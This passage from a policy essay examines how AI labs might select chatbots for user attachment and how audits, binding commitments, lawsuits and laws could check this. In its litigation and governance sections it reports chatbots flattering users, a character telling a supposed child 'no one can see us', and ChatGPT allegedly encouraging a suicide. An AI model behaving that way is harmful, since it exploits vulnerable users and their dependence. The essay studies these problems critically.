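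Character.AI set the firmest limits, but only for minors. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company restricted users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, a limit it would lower in stages until it ended their open-ended chats on 25 November. The initial limit was loose, since the company had earlier said its users averaged 80 minutes. A time limit is simple to check, but teenagers can evade it by passing as adults, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. The company may also have lost users because of the limits. According to Dataconomy, the number of minors on the app had already fallen noticeably after earlier safety measures, which included notices about time spent.

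None of the three companies seems to have published a comparison between people who got these features and similar people who didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic could make one by showing break reminders to a random half of users for a few weeks. Character.AI could have lowered its limit for some teenagers a week before others and asked both groups how they were sleeping and who they had seen.

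## Giving outside auditors enough to check the claim

If OpenAI compared users who saw break reminders with users who didn't and announced a good result, outsiders would have only the company's word for it. The same applies to most of what a lab can say about its metrics, launch rules and training. To convince people who have reason to doubt it, a lab has to show evidence it couldn't easily have faked.

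### Ranking the evidence

| Evidence, easiest to fake first | How a lab could fake it | What it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Write a policy and ignore it | Nothing |
| The lab's own test scores | Publish only the flattering ones | Nothing by themselves |
| Outside tests of the released product | Train the model to pass familiar tests | A large effect on the behaviours tested, but none of the three routes |
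| Bonus plans | Pass on the real target in conversation | Deliberate targeting through pay |
| Launch records and experiment logs | Leave out awkward launches and objections | Unintended selection at launch, and toleration if the records are dated |
| Direct access to reward models and training data | Hand over a different model | Unintended selection during training, and targeting written into the reward |
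| Protected interviews with staff | Get many people to tell the same lie | Deliberate targeting and toleration |

This order is a rough judgement. A bonus plan is a few pages long, whereas a year of experiment logs has thousands of entries that must agree with server records, release notes and staff messages from the time. A forger would have to alter all of them consistently.

A lab's own scores become more credible if outsiders can repeat the test. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced an open benchmark that the company built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Anyone can run it and compare the results with OpenAI's. But the benchmark measures how well a model handles conversations about mental health, and a model could score well while still encouraging attachment.

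Interviews can reveal what a company's own account leaves out, as when employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the Slack channel on sycophancy. But interviews can't rule out unintended selection, because staff may not know it is happening. An auditor therefore needs at least the launch records, the reward models and the interviews to check all three routes.

### How an audit would work

"We do not optimize for attachment" is too vague to test. The auditor and the lab need a claim that could turn out to be false, such as this one about a single year:

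- Every version that shipped would have met its launch criteria without any extra retention among the most reliant users.
- No reward used in training favoured clingy answers over equally warm ones.
- Nobody had a goal or bonus that rose with users' attachment.
- Whenever a measure of dependence got worse, a named manager decided what to do about it within 30 days.

The claim should cover memory, notifications and sales to developers of companion apps as well as the lab's own chatbot. The lab can propose the wording, but the auditor must be free to reject it.

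The auditor then chooses which launches to examine, using server records and release notes because a list from the lab might omit embarrassing ones. Suppose the lab made 60 launches in a year and six contradicted its claim. A random sample of 15 has an 84% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 30 has a 99% chance. The auditor should also include any launch where retention results conflicted with specialists' judgments or safety test results.

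For each sampled launch, the lab gives the auditor the rejected candidates as well as the winner. The auditor recalculates the A/B test results from the raw logs, counting everyone originally assigned to each version, and checks whether the winner would have passed without its gain among the most reliant users. The auditor also runs the same scripted goodbyes on the winner and the runner-up. This is impossible if the lab has deleted the runner-up, so the lab should keep rejected candidates for as long as the launch could be audited.

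An auditor can quickly test a reward model with paired answers, but first has to confirm that it is the one the lab used. One way is to have the model rescore 1,000 answers from the training logs and check that the new scores match the recorded ones. The auditor should also check whether ratings or conversations from dependent users went into the training data.

To look for deliberate targeting of user attachment, the auditor reads product plans and company-wide goals, and compares bonus plans with the bonuses the lab paid. The auditor then interviews people from the product, safety and research teams. The auditor should choose whom to interview, keep managers out of the room, and get a written promise from the lab not to punish anyone for what they say.

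Finally, the auditor publishes the claim, the method, the result for each part, and a list of everything the lab refused to provide. Without that list, readers could think the lab passed a check that the auditor never made.

### One imagined launch

Suppose the sample includes a June release that gave the chatbot a better memory of past conversations. The lab had two candidates and shipped the one with the higher 90-day retention.

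| What the auditor checks | Would pass | Would fail | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The winner's retention was 0.4 points higher among the most reliant users and among everyone else | It was 6 points higher among the most reliant users and no higher among everyone else | Unintended selection at launch |
| Reward model | Clingy answers score 0.01 higher than warm ones, within the margin of error | They score 0.10 higher | Unintended selection in training |
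| Product plan | Memory will save users from repeating themselves | Memory will make users feel they have a friend, so fewer will cancel | Deliberate targeting |
| Dependence measured after 60 days | It rose, and a manager restricted the feature within 30 days | It rose, and nobody answered the researchers for five months | Toleration |

At β = 0.1, the failing reward model would raise the share of clingy answers from 20% to about 40%, while the passing one would probably raise it to no more than about 22%. The release can pass the last check even though dependence rose, because the lab promised only to respond to such findings.

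If the release fails only the A/B check, the auditor should report that the lab selected for retention among reliant users, without accusing anyone of intending it. The lack of intent would not help those users, but it affects the remedy. The lab would need to change its launch rule, whereas a plan to keep users paying by making them feel they have a friend would raise questions about the managers who approved it.

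### Proposals for auditing AI labs

The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent experts to check the safety claims of leading AI developers using confidential information, and they explicitly include emotional dependence among the risks to examine. They describe four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

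| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | Use for a claim about attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with access to one system and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Tests behaviour but largely takes the lab's word about launches |
| 2 | Months, with decision records, samples of training data and logs, and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Can check the launches it samples, if the lab isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
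| 3 | Years, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Can also detect most concealment |
| 4 | Continuous monitoring, designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Can also detect sophisticated fraud |

The imagined audit is closest to level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. OpenAI, with reported revenue of about $50 billion a year, takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. For Character.AI, the same audit would have cost almost a fifth of its August revenue, so a smaller company can more reasonably object to the price.

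Brundage and colleagues wrote that the audits they propose did not yet exist in December 2025, although they count a review of one Anthropic risk report as an early example of level 1. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits. But their argument doesn't depend on that interest, and they are frank about what each level would miss.

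No lab appears to have published an outside audit of engagement or emotional reliance. The closest thing is OpenAI's work with the MIT Media Lab, which the two organizations presented in a joint post, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The studies examined users' conversations and well-being, but not how OpenAI chose which models to launch. OpenAI was also an author, so the work was not an independent check.

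Outsiders have tested released products without the lab's help. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported that in October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, found that safeguards OpenAI had promised in ChatGPT for Teens weren't working. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are enough to disprove a promise that parents will always get an alert, but the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Such a test also can't show whether the company knew about the fault.

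In a New York Times essay, Steven Adler, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, called for labs to publish data on how their products harm users. OpenAI has begun to publish more, including its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). If OpenAI regularly published figures on emotional reliance and kept the definition the same, outsiders could see whether its estimate of 0.15% of weekly users was rising or falling. But OpenAI would still be doing the counting, so an auditor would have to check a sample.

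### How audits fail under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already requires audits of companies whose products may be addictive. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the first audit reports, which 19 companies published at the end of 2024.

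Some auditors skipped the most important questions. KPMG gave no opinion on whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced its risks, and Ernst & Young (EY) gave none on the same question for Facebook. EY said this was because the European Commission was already investigating and might find contrary evidence. Holznagel sees nothing in the law that allows this exception, which would let a company avoid an audit on the very issues for which it is under suspicion.

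In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*). TikTok had offered screen-time tools, including a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors, but the Commission considered such tools insufficient when the app's design itself created the risk. An auditor could have asked for the same data on night-time use a year earlier.

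EY also let Facebook define some of the standards Facebook had to meet. Facebook took "timely" in one rule to mean within 72 hours, and EY had agreed in its contract not to offer legal interpretations. A lab given the same freedom could define dependence so narrowly that hardly anyone qualifies. Slaughter and May, a law firm, argues that the companies lack a clear standard because the Act mentions addictive design only in its recitals, introductory passages with no formal legal force. That complaint about the law is fair, and it also shows why an auditor of a chatbot should settle the definitions before seeing any results.

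Holznagel points out that EY, in its report on YouTube, declined to give any opinion or assurance about how the company designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. Those algorithms choose which videos people see, so this was like auditing a chatbot without testing its reward model. Holznagel also found little sign that auditors had thoroughly tried out the platforms themselves.

FTI Consulting did better under the same law. Despite an open investigation, it examined how X assessed its risks and reported seeing no evidence of a robust and effective assessment. X had chosen and paid FTI, so a company-funded audit can be critical. But an auditor that depends on a few large clients has a reason to go easy on them, and Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings. They would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies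 they have audited. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to fund the audit. For instance, labs could pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors.

Later results look better, with positive opinions rising from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second and negative ones falling from 11% to 6% (KPMG, 2026). These figures seem to leave out obligations on which auditors gave no opinion, because the positive, positive-with-comments and negative opinions add up to 100% each year. KPMG, which had itself audited TikTok, acknowledges that the Commission's investigations still limit the overall conclusions.

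Holznagel could find these faults only because the law requires companies to publish the reports. A lab that hires an auditor voluntarily can keep the results confidential, or influence what the auditor examines and when the findings come out. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and readers assume the others are just as safe. For example, a lab could invite an audit of its work assistant while selling the same model to companion apps.

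### What lawsuits have brought out

Courts can force a company to produce records that it would not give an auditor voluntarily. In August 2026, four American states took Meta to trial in Oakland, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). Meta denied the accusations and argued that it had tried to address overuse.

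The trial also produced a usage figure for a feature much like the chatbots' break reminders. Instagram introduced Take a Break in 2021, and internal documents showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it (Stanciuc, *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less*, 2026). Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the court that he had hoped for more and wished the company had fixed it sooner (NPR, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*, 2026). Such evidence bears on toleration because a court can use it to ask when the company knew a remedy wasn't working and what it did next. By contrast, Isola found that the risk reports Meta published under EU law did not separately analyze harm from designs that encourage heavy use.

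Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, learned in court that employees had limited how much teen safety data he saw, which he called "news to me" (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). An auditor who questioned only the head of a product could wrongly conclude that the company hadn't known. The auditor should also ask the researchers what they found, whom they told, and whether anyone discouraged them from passing it on.

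Bansal and Hendrix (2026) reported in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that, less than ten days into the trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' daily time on its platforms and their late-night access. The trial was due to run until October, so the settlement cut short the public testimony.

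In another case, a Los Angeles jury found in March that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, and that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. A judge has refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, and Meta has appealed, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

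Cases against chatbot makers have revealed less about how companies choose their models. Character.AI's bankruptcy produced the sworn account of its costs and advertising revenue. According to Brinsa, the public filings also include a test in which a researcher pretended to be 12 and a character told the supposed child that "no one can see us". Landymore (2026) reported in *Public Horrified as OpenAI Pushes "Child After Child Into the Grave"* that a lawsuit in July alleged ChatGPT had encouraged a young mother's suicide. A court can learn what a model wrote from a victim's chats, but it would need the launch records to learn why the company released that version.

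Litigation is a poor substitute for an audit because it usually starts after someone has been hurt, and each side's lawyers choose the documents that help their case. Litigation may also discourage companies from writing things down, which is another reason for an auditor to interview staff.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Most of the audit doesn't require anyone to read users' conversations, which a lab can reasonably want to keep private because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Auditors can recalculate the A/B test results from records of which version each person got and when they returned, with the names removed. They can also run a dependence classifier on the lab's own computers and take away only totals, leaving out any that cover very few people. OpenAI and MIT already used classifiers this way in their joint research.

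When an auditor does need to read conversations, the lab can ask users for permission. Allan Brooks gave Adler transcripts longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined, which let Adler run OpenAI's safety tools on them. Volunteers aren't typical users, so their chats are better for finding problems than for estimating how common they are.

Labs don't always treat users' conversations as off limits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small group at OpenAI that reviews disturbing messages and can't keep up with them. Brinsa reports that one bidder offered $10 million for a package that included Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories, in a deal that depended on transferring the histories without asking users again. A company willing to accept those terms could hardly cite privacy as a reason to withhold totals from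 an auditor.

Trade secrets need different protections. Reward models and training methods are valuable, and an auditor who works for several labs could carry ideas from one to another. Companies considering a merger face the same problem and use "clean teams", whose members see the secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. A lab can also require auditors to work on its premises and on computers it controls. Brundage and colleagues describe software that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its inner workings, while the lab can't see the test. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, though only on small systems that weren't in public use.

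The auditor can leave the lab's secrets out of the published report and give the board the full version. The public version can include the finding that clingy answers scored 0.01 higher than warm ones, for example, without describing how the lab built its reward model. If a lab still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against the lab, as financial auditors do. If a lab withheld its experiment logs, the auditor would then report that it could not rule out selection for attachment.

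## Making promises that are costly to break

An audit can establish whether a lab kept its word last year, but users and regulators also want to know whether it will do so next year, when sales may be below target and a warmer chatbot would bring in more money. Publishing a promise costs almost nothing, so a lab that intended to break it could publish the same words as one that intended to keep it.

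### When a promise holds

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain by giving up choices. A general who burns the bridge behind his army makes his threat to stand and fight believable, because he can no longer retreat. Giving up a choice can also make a promise believable. Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, since few people would lend to a company that no court could force to repay them.

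In a 1983 article on credible commitments, another economist, Oliver Williamson, compared business guarantees to hostages. A company can back a promise by handing over something it would hate to lose, such as a large deposit, much as kings once handed over a child to guarantee a treaty. He noted that a good hostage matters a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it. Otherwise the holder may look for an excuse to keep it. A lab that stakes $1 billion on a promise should therefore not let its auditor or a competitor collect the money.

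A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be detected and costly. For a company that weighs only the money, the promise holds when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking it

The penalty is everything the lab would lose if caught, including fines, refunds and departing customers. Suppose a lab could earn an extra $500 million, about 1% of a year's revenue for OpenAI, by choosing chatbot versions for the attachment they create. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion to deter this. If an audit raises the chance to 50%, a penalty above $1 billion is enough, so stronger audits can make up for smaller penalties and vice versa.

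They are imperfect substitutes, though, because auditors make mistakes. If an auditor wrongly accuses 5% of the labs that kept their promise, then keeping it no longer guarantees safety. What deters a lab is the difference between the two chances:

(chance of detection − chance of false accusation) × penalty > gain from breaking it

| Chance of detecting a broken promise | Penalty needed without false accusations | Penalty needed with 5% false accusations | What a lab that keeps its promise then expects to lose |
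|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | $10 billion | $500 million |
| 25% | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $125 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $56 million |
| 90% | $560 million | $590 million | $29 million |

In the first row, a lab that behaves perfectly expects to lose as much to false accusations as it could have earned by cheating. No sensible board would agree to that, so a lab that wants to stake a large sum on its promise should first let in a good auditor.

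Delay weakens a penalty. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, a $5 billion penalty due in five years counts for about $3.1 billion today, and the executives who broke the promise may have left by then. A company also can't lose more than it has. The winning bid for Character.AI's platform included just over $32 million in cash. If that is all a company has to lose, a 50% chance of detection deters it only from breaches that would gain it less than $16 million.

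### Two promises about advertising

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, answers that advertisers have influenced, and product placements that users did not ask for.

Anthropic's reasons are mostly about incentives. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, an ad-funded assistant has to consider whether it could sell them something, as well as what might be keeping them awake. Anthropic argues that even ads that don't affect the answers would reward it for how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. It adds that the most useful conversation might be short. Anthropic is more sceptical of return visits than OpenAI is.

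But the pledge covers only advertising. Anthropic did not promise to ignore time spent or return visits when deciding which version of Claude to launch, and it earns more when subscribers stay. Anthropic therefore overstates its case when it writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer".

The pledge also allows Anthropic to change its policy. Should it need to revisit its approach, Anthropic wrote, "we'll be transparent about our reasons for doing so". It could therefore introduce ads next year and explain why without breaking its word. It would still lose some goodwill, and perhaps the subscribers who chose Claude because it had no ads. Users would also almost certainly notice the change, at least if the ads were recognizable as ads.

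Sam Altman told a Harvard audience in 2024 that he thought of ads as a last resort. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced that it would test them. Altman had not promised to avoid ads, and abandoning his stated reluctance seems to have done the company little harm.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles in January. Ads must serve the company's mission and must not influence answers. Advertisers do not see conversations, and users can switch off personalization or pay for a plan without ads. In the fifth principle, OpenAI promises not to optimize for time spent and to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

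Outsiders can check whether ads carry labels and whether an ad-free plan still exists, but not whether OpenAI optimizes for time spent, because the evidence for that is in its launch records and training rewards. If outsiders have a 1% chance of discovering a breach, deterring one worth $500 million would take a penalty of more than $50 billion, about a year of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's promise still comes closer to the problem than Anthropic's, which is easy to check but doesn't cover how Anthropic selects models.

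A January column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) made a similar distinction. The columnist expected OpenAI to keep its promises about the ads themselves and about personal data in the short term, but thought its promise about time spent "looks harder to maintain".

OpenAI began the test on 9 February. Its announcement ends by listing what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and users' control over their experience. Neither that list nor the core principles OpenAI repeated when it expanded the test in March mention time spent. OpenAI did not withdraw the promise about time spent, and it wrote both times that its ad principles guided the test. An auditor should still ask whether the promise remains in force.

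Some details of the ad test give OpenAI reasons to want users to chat more. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of a chat and to the user's past chats, so users who tell ChatGPT more give OpenAI more information for choosing ads. It does keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. Users on the free plan can turn ads off but then get fewer daily messages, so those who see ads can chat for longer.

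CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, observed that an investor might see value in OpenAI's failure to commit to the status quo. A company that has made no binding promise can show more ads later, and that option is worth money. A binding promise would be convincing because the company would be giving up that option.

### Hitzig's objection

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned the week the test began. She explained why in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted. She does not consider ads immoral, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. She worried that later ones might not, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

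In the test's terms, she was predicting that the gain from breaking the promise would grow while the penalty stayed the same. Her precedent is Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had advertised as giving users more control had exposed private information.

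Hitzig also suggested that OpenAI's principles might already be eroding, because the company reportedly optimized for daily users, "likely" by making its model more flattering. The history of HH, which predates the ads, offers some support for this but doesn't prove it.

She rejected the idea that a lab must choose between running ads and serving only people who can pay, and offered three alternatives. In one, businesses that use AI to do work that employees once did could pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural service. This would remove the reward for showing ads. A lab would still want free users to return if it hoped to sell them a subscription, unless the fund paid for access regardless of how much people used it.

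A lab could instead keep its ads and give binding authority to a board of independent experts and users' representatives. Hitzig would let this board decide which conversations may inform ads, what counts as a material change of policy, and what the company must tell users. She cites German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on content bind the company. To stop the company from selecting for attachment, the board would also need a say over launch metrics, which Hitzig's proposal does not give it.

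Her third proposal is to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative that has a legal duty to those users. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, store their health data there and decide case by case whether researchers may use it. If ChatGPT's users could refuse to let OpenAI use their past chats to choose ads, the company would earn less from what the widower confides. But it could still show him an ad for soup whenever he asked for a recipe, so it would still want him to come back.

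OpenAI does not appear to have answered Hitzig directly. The nearest thing to a reply is in its January announcement, where it wrote that its subscription and enterprise businesses were already strong and that ads could "play a part" in a diverse revenue model. A company that doesn't depend on ads can more easily refuse a change that would make its answers worse, and advertising is a small share of OpenAI's revenue.

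However, an extra $500 million tempts a company with varied revenue as much as one without. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public would probably add pressure for fast growth. Varied revenue also helps less when several sources reward the same thing. Subscriptions don't encourage biased product recommendations, but they do reward return visits, so OpenAI's argument is stronger for its promise about answers than for one about attachment.

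### Who can overrule whom

A lab can also change who makes its decisions, so that the people in charge have less to gain from breaking a promise. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. In the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes its purpose as developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

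Directors could defend almost any decision about a warm chatbot as a reasonable balance. Anthropic has written that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so the student could not.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill this gap. The Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees choose new trustees and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which is enough to elect the other three directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows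 ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who might demand more engagement, but not from the need to pay its bills. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sale, so it can pay, but whoever runs the company will want revenue to grow. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the offer price of $83, the 20% that each founder keeps would still be worth about $4 billion.

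Other people can also overrule the Trust. In 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Fortune (2026) called the investors' power a "kill switch" in June. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees join them, and that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

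On that reading, the Trust's power depends on the consent of the people it is supposed to check. Anthropic's employees may care deeply about its mission, but they also own its stock. In the first half of 2026, the company recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay for about 5,300 people, or roughly $415,000 each.

Outsiders can judge how strong a commitment is only if they can read its exact terms, including its exit clause. Early in October 2026, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no clause in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that the clause must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

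Even a secure Trust would have only an indirect effect on attachment. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If a product team wanted to ship a version of Claude that kept many more of its most reliant users, the Trust could respond by electing different directors, but only if it knew about the plan. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for such decisions to go to the board.

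The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has more direct power over launches. It appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company, and under an agreement with California's attorney general, its safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A committee with this power could have stopped HH, but only if it had heard about the testers' doubts and regarded flattery as a safety matter. Stokel-Walker reports that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. The agreement may also change. One person told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it should the company's structure make a share sale difficult.

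A board may be unable to enforce a decision that staff and investors oppose, even when it has the legal power to make it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within four days after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so the episode did not test whether the board could stop a dangerous product. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. An auditor could look for a launch that a lab delayed in a bad quarter.

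### What Anthropic told investors about its revenue

Anthropic's S-1 gives some indication of how much the company depends on attached users. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found that the company earned its money from metered usage and subscriptions, with no ad tier or sponsored answers. This is consistent with the ad-free pledge, but reporting this year's revenue doesn't commit the company to staying ad-free next year.

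Anthropic also reported "net revenue retention" of about 900%, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The term normally means what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what they spent a year earlier, though it sounds like user retention. At 900%, a business that paid $1 million would now pay $9 million, perhaps because its engineers write far more code with Claude. The figure doesn't measure how many individual subscribers cancelled or how long they chatted.

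The filing also reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, including more than 1,900 above $1 million and about 250 above $10 million. If each had spent only the minimum for its group, these customers would account for about $5 billion, or 15% of Anthropic's revenue in that period. Their true share is probably far higher, but an investor can't tell from these counts alone whether consumers supply 5% of revenue or half of it.

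### Stronger promises a lab could make

A lab could write its promise into its charter. Stokel-Walker reports that changing Anthropic's structure takes substantial agreement from several parties. A ban on ads with the same protection would be as hard to remove. The purpose stated in Anthropic's charter mentions neither ads nor attachment. A charter suits a simple rule like a ban on ads, but not launch metrics, which a lab may have to correct quickly if they turn out to reward the wrong thing.

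A lab could apply Schelling's point about lawsuits in its contracts with users. It could promise to refund subscribers a year of fees if an independent auditor finds that it selected models for user attachment. At $20 a month, each refund would be $240, so a lab with 4.2 million subscribers would risk about $1 billion. The lab would have to pay automatically, since dependent users are unlikely to sue. It would also have to give up the right to change the clause at short notice. Free users have no fees to recover, so the lab could pay an equivalent sum on their behalf into a fund for research on dependence.

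A lab could also publish a measure of dependence and pay a penalty when it rises above a stated limit. Some companies already issue bonds whose interest rate goes up if they miss an environmental target. The penalty must be large enough to deter the lab. An extra quarter of a percentage point on $10 billion of bonds costs $25 million a year, which would hardly deter a lab with $500 million to gain. An auditor should fix the definition in advance and recalculate the figure. The contract should also require a holdout group for comparison, since the measure could rise simply because lonelier people have joined.

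Finally, a lab can make leaving easy by letting users export their conversations and what the chatbot remembers about them in a form that a competitor can import. Users can then punish a broken promise by switching. But at the earlier example's lifetime value of $187.50 per subscriber, about 5.3 million subscribers would have to cancel before the lab lost $1 billion.

Easy export also makes retention more informative, because fewer people stay only to avoid starting again. It helps people like the accountant most, since she could move her spreadsheet questions to another chatbot in an afternoon. The widower could take his conversations with him, but another company's model might not sound like the one he says good night to. The student might move her history to a new chatbot and keep the same habit there.

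## Setting the same legal limits for every company

If one lab holds back a version that keeps users through attachment, a competitor can launch something similar and win those users. A promise such as a charter or a refund clause doesn't solve this because it binds only the lab that makes it, but a law can bind both labs.

### When a shared rule helps the companies it restricts

Suppose two companies each make $1 billion a year in profit if neither fosters attachment. Fostering it costs a company $200 million a year in longer chats, lawsuits and lost business customers. But if only one company does it, that company also takes $500 million of profit from the other.

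| | B abstains | B fosters attachment |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | A earns $1,000 million, B earns $1,000 million | A earns $500 million, B earns $1,300 million |
| A fosters attachment | A earns $1,300 million, B earns $500 million | A earns $800 million, B earns $800 million |

Whatever B does, A earns $300 million more by fostering attachment, and B has the same incentive. So both do it, and each ends up with $800 million instead of $1 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A law with an expected penalty above $300 million would make abstaining the better choice for each company and leave each $200 million better off. If regulators catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed $600 million. The companies could also agree to abstain, but neither could easily check that the other was complying, and an agreement between competitors to limit their products may break antitrust law.

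The argument fails if users value restraint and can see it. Suppose customers worth $400 million a year would leave a company that fosters attachment for one that doesn't. A company that fosters it alone then earns $900 million, less than if it abstained, so the companies need no law. Users can see some kinds of restraint, such as Anthropic's decision not to run ads, but they can't see which metrics a company uses to decide on a launch. They also may not want restraint, as HH's popularity in testing suggests.

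The argument also fails if attachment enlarges the whole market. Suppose fostering attachment brings each company another $400 million from people who would otherwise chat less. Both then earn $1.2 billion when both do it, which is $200 million more than each would earn under a ban. Legislators would have to justify the ban by its benefit to users, over the companies' objections. This is probably the case for companion apps, whose customers pay for the bond. A lab that sells mainly to businesses would lose much less from a ban, so its support for one is weak evidence that its consumer product is harmless.

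### What California passed and what it dropped

California's Senate Bill 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

Companies must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, then at least every three hours of continuing use it must also remind them to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

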